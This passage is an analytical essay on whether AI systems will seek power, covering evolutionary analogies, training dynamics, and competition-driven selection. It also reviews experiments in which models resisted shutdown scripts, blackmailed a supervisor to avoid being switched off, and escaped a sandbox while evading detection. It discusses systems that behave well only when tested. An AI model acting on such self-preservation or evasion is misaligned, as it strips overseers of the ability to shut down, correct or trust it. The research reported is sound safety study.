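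Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution. Plants pass on their genes through fixed responses, but humans make plans, and few of us plan to make our genes more common. Evolution selected for spreading genes but produced minds that want other things. In a footnote, they call this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say that they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. It has nevertheless become a standard example. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls it famous, and lists pleasure, love and curiosity among the things that humans pursue instead of offspring.

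Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* illustrates the mismatch by imagining agents that care only about spreading their genes. They would never use birth control, and they would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, whether or not they liked the taste. Natural selection did not produce such agents. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain how separate desires could promote reproduction instead. Prehistoric people who pursued a hot meal, a sharper axe or a popular friend left more descendants than people who sat idly looking at the water. Those desires served reproduction quite well until humans became clever enough to invent birth control.

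Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to favour persistence, because AI companies want systems that can solve hard problems such as curing ageing, and a system that gives up easily won't solve them. The system could persist without feeling determined, just as the chess computer Deep Blue played without any passion for chess. But a persistent system may still end up with the wrong goal. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they compare the people who train AI systems to natural selection, not to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles.

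If this is right, the sceptics were too quick to assume that people will choose what an AI system wants. But the precedent shows only that the system may want something other than its training target. To conclude that it will want power, we need the convergence argument, or a reason to think that training would make the system want power for its own sake, as it seems to have done with keys.

The precedent also counts against Watson's argument. Just as parents can be content with two children, a system might be content with a modest result even if its training always favoured a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, that love and friendship depended on features of human evolution that are missing from AI training, such as the need to find mates and to cooperate and compete in bands of hunter-gatherers. Envy and ambition for rank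 presumably depended on the same conditions, so we have no more reason to expect them from training alone than we have to expect love or friendship.

### Genomes, brains and networks

Steve Byrnes thinks that training an AI system is more like learning during a person's lifetime than like evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he matches the human genome with the code that engineers write, and the way an adult thinks with the trained system. The engineers take the place of evolution in this comparison, because they write the code.

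Byrnes supports this with the history of engineering. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed generations of aircraft and keep the ones that flew best. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms directly. Byrnes therefore expects engineers to design the learning algorithm for general AI and then add a reward function by trial and error. But he says that giving the trained system the right goals would be very difficult whether engineers design the algorithm or find it through an evolution-like search.

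Quintin Pope draws a stronger conclusion in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Natural selection acts on human behaviour only indirectly, through genes that build a brain, which then learns for a lifetime. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Death then erases everything it learned except what culture preserves, and selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Nobody trains AI systems this way, because training directly adjusts the network that acts.

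Pope also denies that birth control shows what happens when a trained system meets a new situation. A modern woman has been learning in the modern world all her life, rather than forming her mind in the Stone Age and then coming across the contraceptive pill. He regards ancient and modern humans as different training runs of the same kind of learner, so we can't infer from the differences between them how one trained system would behave in two environments.

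This is a serious objection, but the circuits that make sex and sugar rewarding did carry over from the old environment. Selection shaped them there, and they still guide learning in a world with contraceptives and cheap sweets. Developers could create a similar mismatch by designing a reward for one set of tasks and using it for another. One difference that supports Pope is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't favour those who valued it. A language model learns about honesty and obedience from its training text, so developers can at least try to train it to value them.

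| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Training an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mixture of genes in a population | Connections in one brain | The parameters of one network |
| What drives the change | Differences in numbers of offspring | Reward signals and errors of prediction | A score or error that developers define |
| Effect on behaviour | Indirect, because genes build a brain that then learns | Direct | Direct |
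| What counts as success | Leaving more offspring than rivals | Whatever the brain's reward circuits respond to | Whatever the developers' measure favours |

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that it is "quite a leap" to stop citing evolution altogether because we can explain one development in human history. By that standard, we would have to throw out most arguments from similar cases. A reasonable compromise is to treat evolution as proof that such a mismatch can happen, but as weak evidence of how often it will. The experiments with keys and coins are better evidence on that question because gradient training produced those agents.

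*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* offers a more optimistic reading of human history, arguing that intelligence enormously increased our reproductive success. If intelligent species usually came to act against their own reproductive fitness, we might expect to find the ruins of civilisations whose builders' intelligence led them to stop reproducing, and we know of none. But we know of only one species that has built a civilisation, so the absence of such ruins is weak evidence. Humans may also have reproduced successfully without wanting to spread their genes, as falling birth rates in rich countries suggest.

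*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to selective breeding, and Boudry and Friederich also favour a comparison with domestication. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, just as developers decide what to reward. Cattle have competed for thousands of generations to be chosen by breeders, and their fitness is as relative as that of wild stags, yet they have become placid. This may be the best short reply to Watson, because it shows that selection for relative fitness can produce docile animals when somebody rewards docility. It is less reassuring about AI systems that could deceive their developers. Boudry accepts that developers may increasingly select for good behaviour without understanding what produces it, as dog breeders did for most of history.

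### Does the target move?

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent, the usual training method, as a kind of selection. A network starts with a great variety of random connections, and training strengthens the ones that reduce error. Even on this description, training differs from natural selection because it moves directly toward a target and has no built-in way to create new variation. The target also need not involve rivals.

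A very small model shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies its input by a single adjustable number w, and that the right output for an input of 2 is 6. We measure its error by squaring the difference between its output and 6. The training rule is

new w = old w − 0.1 × slope

where the slope tells us how fast the error rises as w increases. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 16 and the slope is −16. The rule therefore changes w to 2.6, which gives an output of 5.2 and an error of only 0.64. The next step takes w to 2.92. When w reaches 3, the error and the slope are both zero, and training stops changing the model. No other model appears anywhere in the calculation.

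Some training is scored like a test with right and wrong answers. A system that gets 100 out of 100 can't improve its score, whether another system got 60 or 100. The first two steps of the fitness argument fail for this kind of training, because a system can score high enough that it has nothing more to gain.

In self-play, by contrast, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaGo did to master the board game Go. *SPIRAL* (2025) applies the method to language models in two-player games, and notes that the opponent improves at the same rate, so the system always faces a challenge. In *Stratagem* (2026), the two players' rewards at the end of a game always add up to zero. On average, the system wins only as often as its copy, however good it becomes. This is very similar to relative fitness, which also has a fixed average.

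Developers have practical reasons for using such methods. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) argues that models depend on queries from people, which are limited in number and difficulty. Self-play can supply new challenges without those queries. However, a single game may limit how far a model can improve. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, and neither can gain by changing how it plays. *GameSmith* (2026) scales up self-play with newly created games, which should raise that limit.

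Some training methods compare a system's answers with one another. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so training makes the answer that scored 0.6 more likely. Later the model improves, and its four answers score 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. The average is now 0.8, so training makes an answer that scores 0.6 less likely. The standard rises with the model's performance, much as the forager's benchmark did in Rayo and Becker's theory of happiness. But the test has a maximum score of 1, and if all four answers reach it, the comparison favours none of them and the model stops changing.

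As with the forager, the comparison helps separate good choices from good luck. In the 2019 exchange, Bengio described a related method that uses a learned estimate of how well the system is doing as a baseline to reduce random variation, not as the objective.

The maximum disappears when human judges choose the better of two answers. A common formula for learning a reward from such choices is

chance that the judge prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

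If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that people prefer A is about 73 per cent. The chance is the same if they score 12 and 11, because only the gap matters. A better answer can always score higher, so "never enough" is true of the training target, but a system beats a rival answer by writing something people like more.

### Why beating rivals need not become a goal

Training a system on a relative score doesn't by itself make it want to beat anyone. Training strengthens whatever produced the winning behaviour, which might be a desire to win or a collection of good moves. *Stratagem* says that ordinary self-play tends to teach a model rules of thumb specific to the game it is playing. A model can use such rules without any view about its opponent, just as a person can win at cards by remembering which cards have been played.

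Often the system also cannot act against its rivals. When a model writes four separate answers, none of them can lower another's score. A system that plays chess against a copy of itself learns to take the copy's pieces, but it gets no practice in taking resources outside the game, such as the copy's electricity.

Training on games where one player's gain is always the other's loss doesn't settle whether a system will learn to value its own score or finishing ahead. In such games, getting a high score, giving the opponent a low score and finishing ahead always go together, so nothing in training favours one goal over the other. Suppose we then offer the system a choice between an outcome where both players get 5 points and one where it gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A system that had learned to value its own score would take the first, while one that had learned to value finishing ahead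 would take the second, giving up one point to deprive the other player of five. Similarly, the training of the agent that learned to collect keys didn't favour valuing chests over valuing keys.

Developers could deal with this by including games in which both players can do well, and they would have some reason to try. *SPIRAL* reports that models trained on competitive games also got better at reasoning outside those games, and if skills carry over, attitudes to opponents might too. But a skill such as working through the possible cases helps with almost any problem, whereas a wish to see others lose would get in the way of most useful work.

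Pope objects that training shapes an AI system much more directly than selection shapes a person. This directness helps if developers reward what they really want. But if they reward a system for defeating others, it may learn that goal more faithfully than humans learned to want descendants. Selection's indirectness lets people be satisfied with two children, but there would be no similar protection against a system trained to defeat others.

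### What is left of the fitness argument

Watson's claim that there is never enough applies to self-play and to contests between answers, but not to training on fixed tests. His claim that power leads to success applies wherever tasks reward power. Fixed tests can do so too, since a system may need access to other computers to get full marks. A relative target is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for training to favour power.

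The argument that a system will want unlimited power because power helps it succeed is no stronger for machines than for humans. Developers can penalize a system for gaining unnecessary power during training, much as selection limited thirst. But if extra power was useful in every training task, they may not notice that the system has learned to want too much of it.

Although AI systems never went through natural selection, which is the sceptics' main point, Watson suggests they might still pick up an appetite for power from human writing, because natural selection shaped the people who wrote it. People could also train systems in conditions more like those of the male elephants. The most worrying training would put many agents in a shared environment, where each could take resources from the others and would do better if the others could no longer compete.

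## Could competition among AI systems select for power-seeking?

Competition could favour power-seeking after training as well as during it. Companies copy some AI systems, sell them widely and build new systems from them, and they retire others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that this process is a form of natural selection. He expects it to spread selfish, power-seeking systems even if nobody sets out to build them. If he is right, the sceptics' point that AI systems have no evolved drives may be true only for now.

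### Three conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks calls these variation, retention and differential fitness, and illustrates them with web browsers. Browsers had different features, each version kept much of the one before, and users gave up on Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure. Microsoft then built its new browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even through a competitor.

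AI systems could meet the conditions for natural selection. They vary because an army, a bank and a student want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers often modify an earlier version or, when training from scratch, reuse designs and data that worked before. Systems that are cheaper or more accurate gain more users.

Hendrycks thinks some harmful traits would help an AI system spread. Suppose two systems do a job equally well, but a company can switch one off in a minute and has tied the other into its payroll and customer records. The company is more likely to keep the second. Or suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also cheat when cheating would help. Hendrycks expects these agents to do better in general,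 and other companies to copy them.

Willingness to cheat can also be a disadvantage, though, because customers who learn of it may go elsewhere. Conversely, Bostrom's agent got better deals when its partners could see that it valued keeping promises. So this part of the argument assumes that cheating usually stays hidden or goes unpunished.

Hendrycks argues that it isn't enough for some developers to build safe systems, because others will build less scrupulous ones that win more business. He notes that engineers could inspect the rules behind the chess computer Deep Blue, but developers later moved to deep learning, which was less transparent but worked better. This is good evidence that developers will give up a property that helps with safety for better performance, though a system can be hard to understand without seeking power.

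Hendrycks also does not expect AI systems to evolve kindness towards humans. Animals often help relatives, who share their genes, or others who may return the favour. AI systems have no human relatives, and we might have little to offer them once they became far more capable than us. He compares our position to that of ravens, with which people rarely cooperate. But dogs aren't our relatives either, and friendly dogs do well because people decide which dogs breed.

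### A small model of selection and removal

A made-up example shows how much depends on what people remove. Suppose there are two kinds of AI system. One kind seeks power, makes up 1 per cent of all systems, and gains 5 per cent more copies than the other in each round of copying. The odds, meaning the number of power-seeking systems for each of the others, are then

odds after n rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.05ⁿ

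After 94 rounds, the power-seeking kind is still just short of half the population. After 95 rounds, it makes up 51 per cent.

Now suppose people find and remove 10 per cent of the power-seeking systems in each round. Each round then multiplies the odds by 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945. After 95 rounds, only about one system in 21,000 seeks power. Any removal rate above about 4.8 per cent makes the share of power-seeking systems fall. At 4 per cent their share still grows, but it takes 577 rounds to pass half.

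Removal works only if it targets the power-seeking systems. If people discard 10 per cent of both kinds, the odds grow exactly as before. Removal by some developers also doesn't stop power-seeking from spreading among other developers' systems. Suppose half of all developers remove power-seeking systems at the 10 per cent rate, the other half remove none, and each group builds only on its own systems. After 95 rounds, power-seeking systems have almost disappeared from the first group and make up just over half of the second. Hendrycks fears something close to this.

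The length of a round matters too. Ninety-five rounds take about three months if systems copy themselves daily, but about 32 years if each round is a new product released every four months. By then, developers will probably have redesigned their systems from the ground up. Hendrycks imagines millions of generations within a human lifetime. That pace could happen if AI systems took over their own development, but it is far faster than a company releasing a few models a year.

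### Wild animals and domestic ones

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that these conditions are minimal and that a process can meet them while differing greatly from evolution in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine*, they borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them in small, undirected ways. AI developers take ideas from many rivals at once, make large changes with some idea of what those changes will do, and, most importantly, choose which systems to keep.

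Biologists usually count animals as domesticated if humans control their reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do. But people often kill a dog that attacks them, or stop it from breeding, so aggression that would help a wolf can leave a dog with no descendants. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks uses a broad sense of "natural selection" to show that it applies to AI, and then a narrower sense, in which nobody does the selecting, to predict selfishness. This seems right, because Lewontin's conditions imply that a population will change, but not in which direction.

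Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, however. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI weapons for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich would call those weapons domesticated, because the army would decide which ones to copy.

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. In an appendix, he says that people choosing between AI systems often have little real choice, because a company that falls behind its rivals may not survive. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and writes that, on this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

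Boudry and Friederich reply that strong competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers partly on their safety records, and this competition, together with regulation, has made flying much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, the discovery of serious security failures helped bankrupt Pan Am. Safety standards in nuclear power also rose because safety was rewarded, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode them.

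Airline passengers have a reason to reward safety because they are on the plane. A company that uses an AI agent to mislead other people may gain from the deception, and so has no such reason to replace the agent. Preventing this harm would then depend more on regulation and liability. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, which fail in a few well-understood ways. They argue that a technology with many uses will also go through many kinds of tests, and they see no reason why those tests would favour selfishness. Their argument is reassuring as long as the tests can detect selfishness.

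### What breeders can't see

The debate continued in 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied in a commentary that they had exaggerated how close we are to ecosystem scenarios.

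In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding can go wrong. Developers can judge a very complex system only by how it behaves, and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If customers then give the system ten million tasks, we should expect about a hundred disasters.

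Boudry agrees that this is probably true and somewhat risky, but responds with his comparison to dog breeders, who also didn't understand what they were selecting. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because a bad dog can hurt only the people near it, while a company may run millions of copies of the same AI system.

A system that recognised a test might also behave well until the test was over. Boudry and Friederich think that arguing from this possibility risks circularity, since a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. For natural selection to explain that selfishness, systems would have to grow gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations without their developers responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

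The argument doesn't explain where the first selfish system comes from, but selection only spreads variants that already exist, and a flaw in training could supply one. In the model, suppose one in ten of the power-seeking systems behaves well whenever anyone tests it, and that its copies do the same. These systems start as 0.1 per cent of the population. Even if testing removes 10 per cent of the other power-seeking systems each round, these pass half the population after 142 rounds, 47 rounds later than power-seeking systems would have without testing. By then, the tests can't catch almost any of the power-seeking systems that remain. Developers would need some other way to find them, such as examining what happens inside the systems.

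### What would competition select for?

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own design or information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions. By this definition, software that puts people out of work can be selfish without knowing what a human is. Such systems could spread very widely without resisting anyone's control.

In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between who does the work and whose values direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith expects AI systems eventually to outcompete humans at almost all work, but they could do that work on our behalf, so human values wouldn't necessarily lose.

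Hendrycks also says that seeking power can make a selfish system less successful. An agent that keeps everything for itself may lose to one that gives up some of its resources to create other agents, which then help one another. He doubts that a system obsessed with paperclips would do well among rivals that aren't. He therefore speaks of "fitness convergence" instead of instrumental convergence, meaning that different systems would come to share whatever traits help them spread, and would seek power only where doing so helps them spread.

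Competition could therefore spread at least three kinds of AI system, and owners might find it hard to tell which kind they have until they try to take away some of its access.

| Kind of system | Why its owner keeps it | What happens when the owner reduces its access |
|---|---|---|
| Pleases its owner | It does what the owner asks, or seems to | It gives up the access |
| Behaves as if it wanted power | The business has come to depend on it | It gives up the access, but the business suffers |
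| Wants power | It gets good results | It may resist, or look for access elsewhere |

Buyers select most directly for systems that please them. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry says that developers select for friendliness and obedience, and in ChatGPT's case even for obsequiousness. Hendrycks worries that training on people's approval can reward a system for telling them what they want to hear. A system that flatters its owner may gain a good deal of influence over them without wanting any.

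Buyers can also spread power-seeking without intending to, if the systems that seek power tend to get good results. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems seek power, and companies build the next generation from the 50 systems with the best results. If 8 of the 10 are among those 50, the proportion rises from 10 to 16 per cent. If only 5 are, it stays at 10 per cent. If 8 are but the companies recognise and reject 4 of them, 4 of the remaining 46 systems seek power, and the proportion falls to just under 9 per cent.

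Whether competition selects for power-seeking will probably depend on the kind of work. An agent that negotiates contracts may get better results if it collects information and contacts without being asked, while a system that translates letters would gain nothing by doing so.

### Which conditions do present systems meet?

Commercial AI systems already meet all three of Lewontin's conditions in the minimal sense, but with a lot of human help. Developers introduce differences between systems and carry features over from one version to the next, and they and their customers decide which systems succeed. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

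To evolve outside human control, AI systems would have to meet the conditions without this help. They have made the most progress with copying. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. The researchers say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but that it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

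For natural selection to occur among AI systems, copies would have to differ in ways that they passed on, and those differences would have to affect how many further copies they made. Copying alone isn't enough, because selection can't favour one of two identical systems over the other. For this reason, Boudry and Friederich regard most computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection.

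One of Boudry's readers objected that the boundary between domesticated and feral systems had already collapsed when agents running on OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had spread their activity across many short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. This was a serious failure of control, and it makes self-copying outside the laboratory easier to imagine. But agents that spread quickly across many machines are not evolving unless new variants arise and outgrow the old ones.

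Researchers have produced all three conditions in a controlled experiment. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network copied its equivalent of a genome, and copying errors supplied the mutations. Networks that were better at sorting examples into categories produced more offspring. The networks adapted to this task, and their mutation rate also evolved.

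These networks were still domesticated, since the researchers had chosen the task that determined how much they reproduced, and power would not have helped them reproduce more. For contrast, Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory, and the winners use its printers to make more robots like themselves. Power lets these robots control their own reproduction, so selection would favour whatever helped them take and keep it. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that after many generations of such competition, AI systems could become dominant and resist being switched off.

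AI systems could also evolve much faster than animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announcing the paper on evolvable AI, notes that such systems could pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce. Boudry, who is much less alarmed about present systems, supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

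Boudry also mentions that parasites almost never kill off their entire host population and that viruses often become less lethal over time. These precedents suggest that human extinction may be less likely, but a parasite can kill a great many hosts without killing them all.

### Would power-seekers win in the end?

Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent AI systems would direct their own evolution rather than submit to blind selection. A system might well choose how to improve itself. But unless it also controlled the other systems, it would still have to compete with them, whatever changes they had chosen to make to themselves.

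If this competition never ends, a system that cares mainly about having power in the distant future seems well placed, because it has a reason to do whatever helps it survive until then. A sufficiently capable system would also attend to its present needs, even though these may often conflict with its future ones. In a small tribe, for example, a person who schemes to become leader may lose the friends she needs to get through the winter. A sufficiently capable planner would see this and be a good friend for as long as that was useful.

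This shows that systems that want long-run power could survive competition, but not that competition would eliminate all the others. A system that wanted power only to protect forests might behave exactly like one that wanted it for its own sake. Selection acts on what systems do, so it would favour neither until the first began spending its resources on forests.

Carlsmith discusses the same idea as the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources. For example, an agent that wants happiness and an agent that wants paperclips can compete in the same way and differ only in how they use their gains in the end.

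The assumption fails if some values give an agent an advantage. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that value nothing except growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. When they reach a new galaxy, they burn it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even just to make paperclips, would not do this. The agents that want happiness and paperclips could agree to avoid a wasteful race, since both would lose by it. The locusts would have no reason to agree, because they want to burn resources.

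A small difference in values can lead to a large difference in resources over time. Suppose two systems start with equal resources, and whatever they reinvest grows by 10 per cent a round. One reinvests everything, while the other first sets aside 1 per cent of its resources each round to look after forests. After 100 rounds, the second system has only about 27 per cent of their combined resources. It could keep up by leaving the forests until the competition was over, but if the competition never ended, it would never get to look after them.

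This supports a conclusion like Watson's better than relative fitness alone does, because any spending on something other than growth reduces a system's share. But it assumes that reinvestment is always equally productive. If growth slowed as resources ran out, or if large systems attracted more attacks, a system could spend some of its resources on forests without falling further behind.

The competition might also end. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space. If so, agents could keep what they had claimed without matching the locusts' growth. The commenter estimates that leaving the locusts alone would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent or limit competition from locust-like systems. But he worries that anyone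 with enough power to do this might use it oppressively or prevent useful change.

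## Do present AI systems seek power, and why?

Some AI systems already act to keep themselves running, or take more access than their users have allowed, though mostly in experiments. Their reasons are harder to establish. Suppose a language model solving maths problems learns that a script will soon shut it down, and renames the script to stop it from running. The model may want to stay on so that it can finish the problems, or it may value staying on for its own sake. Its instructions may not make clear whether the maths or the shutdown takes priority. It may be imitating the computers in science fiction, which often fight to stay on. Or it may suspect that it is being tested, and think that the real puzzle is to get past the script. We can learn the motive from an experiment only if these explanations predict different results.

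### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers placed sixteen models from several companies in a simulated company email system and deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals (*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, 2026). In the best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 inferred from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad (2026) uses this episode to introduce the evidence on shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

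Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's later post *Teaching Claude why*. Most of the sixteen models engaged in blackmail, spying or similar behaviour. Telling them not to blackmail anyone or leak information made this rarer but didn't prevent it completely.

The threat in this scenario endangered both the model and its goal, so blackmail made sense for an agent that cared about either. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a follow-up in which the rate of blackmail fell from about 39 per cent to about 1 per cent when ten models also had an outside channel for raising concerns. So these models mostly used blackmail when they lacked a better option. This doesn't show whether they were protecting themselves or their goals, because either motive would lead an agent to prefer a safe route to a risky one.

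Anthropic considered whether its later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether the behaviour was already present in the pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text. It now thinks the behaviour came largely from the pre-trained model. When it ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off. At the time of Claude 4, the great majority of that training was conversations without tool use, so the model had little practice at behaving well as an agent.

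Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. That may be right, but a model could learn to blackmail from text that isn't about AI, such as accounts of employees who scheme to keep their jobs or advice on protecting a plan from interference.

The remedies that worked give some further evidence about the cause. Training on examples in which Claude resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When Anthropic rewrote the examples to include reasoning about values, the figure fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma, worked just as well. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs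 cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This is consistent with the idea that the model had learned the behaviour from fiction, but good examples might improve its conduct whatever the cause.

Since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in this test. Developers can evidently train the behaviour away in a scenario they know about. Such training is less certain to work in other scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

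The Next Web (2026) points out that a victim of blackmail suffers the same harm whether the model wants to survive or only imitates something that does. The difference still matters for prevention. If the model is copying stories, better training text may be enough to prevent the blackmail. If it is working out that blackmail protects its goal, the same reasoning could lead it to harmful actions that don't appear in any story.

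### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

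Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message told models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 did so in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still did in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the message added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave shutdown priority over all other instructions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* puts Grok 4's rate at about 90 per cent despite a strong instruction. Palisade varied the instruction's wording and placement, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment.

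Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and measured how often the model immediately requested the next problem, allowing the shutdown to happen.

| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown comes as a surprise | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to comply | 84% |
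| Instructions also put shutdown ahead of the maths | 100% |
| The same, but the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

This measure is stricter than Palisade's, because a model that paused to save its work counted as failing to comply. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. Rare resistance is still possible, since even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

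The last version in the table is the most informative about motive. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after finishing the maths as before. Gemini didn't resist after finishing, which suggests that it had tried to stay on in order to finish. Its written reasoning also suggests this. Whenever it failed to comply in the version with the advance warning, it said it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress.

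In many runs, the model also seemed to suspect a puzzle. Among the runs where it didn't comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of those in the surprise version and 89 per cent of those with the advance warning. One reader objected that the warning was fairly clear, and that someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to let others take their pen wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers replied by comparing the model to a player in an escape room who hears that taking a key will end the game early, and who might reasonably look for a way to take the key and keep playing.

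Palisade's follow-up, which appeared while the DeepMind team was preparing its analysis, provides some evidence on the other side. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and when the DeepMind team tried them in its set-up, it found them less effective than its own. Palisade also found that models resisted more when told that they would never run again, and labelled this "survival behaviour". Unclear instructions can't easily explain that increase, because telling a model that it will never run again doesn't make its instructions less clear. It does make the scene more dramatic, though, and so more like a story or a test. Both findings could also be right if some models mildly prefer to keep running but show it only when their instructions leave room for it. The DeepMind team allows for such a preference, but thinks this experiment is too sensitive to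 wording to measure it.

Readers of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* disagreed about how reassuring its conclusion was. One argued that a model needs no lasting wish to survive, because it can work out in each new task that shutdown would interfere. Another replied that if goals come from the user's instructions, developers can also use instructions to set limits and tell the model that those limits come first. The first reader doubted that developers could name every harmful method in advance.

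This disagreement is partly about what "ambiguity" explains. Unclear priorities can explain why the model thought it was free to resist, but it also needed a reason, which was to finish the maths. The convergence argument predicts this kind of behaviour even in a system with no survival instinct, such as Russell's coffee robot. The experiment is some evidence that models can treat staying on as a means to an end, and it counts against a strong desire to stay on for its own sake.

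Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that we can infer from this how a future system would behave when its actions threatened a catastrophe. Nobody would have been harmed if the models had finished the maths problems they were working on. A system that resists shutdown to answer one more question might comply if it learned that continuing would kill people.

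### Shortcuts in ordinary work

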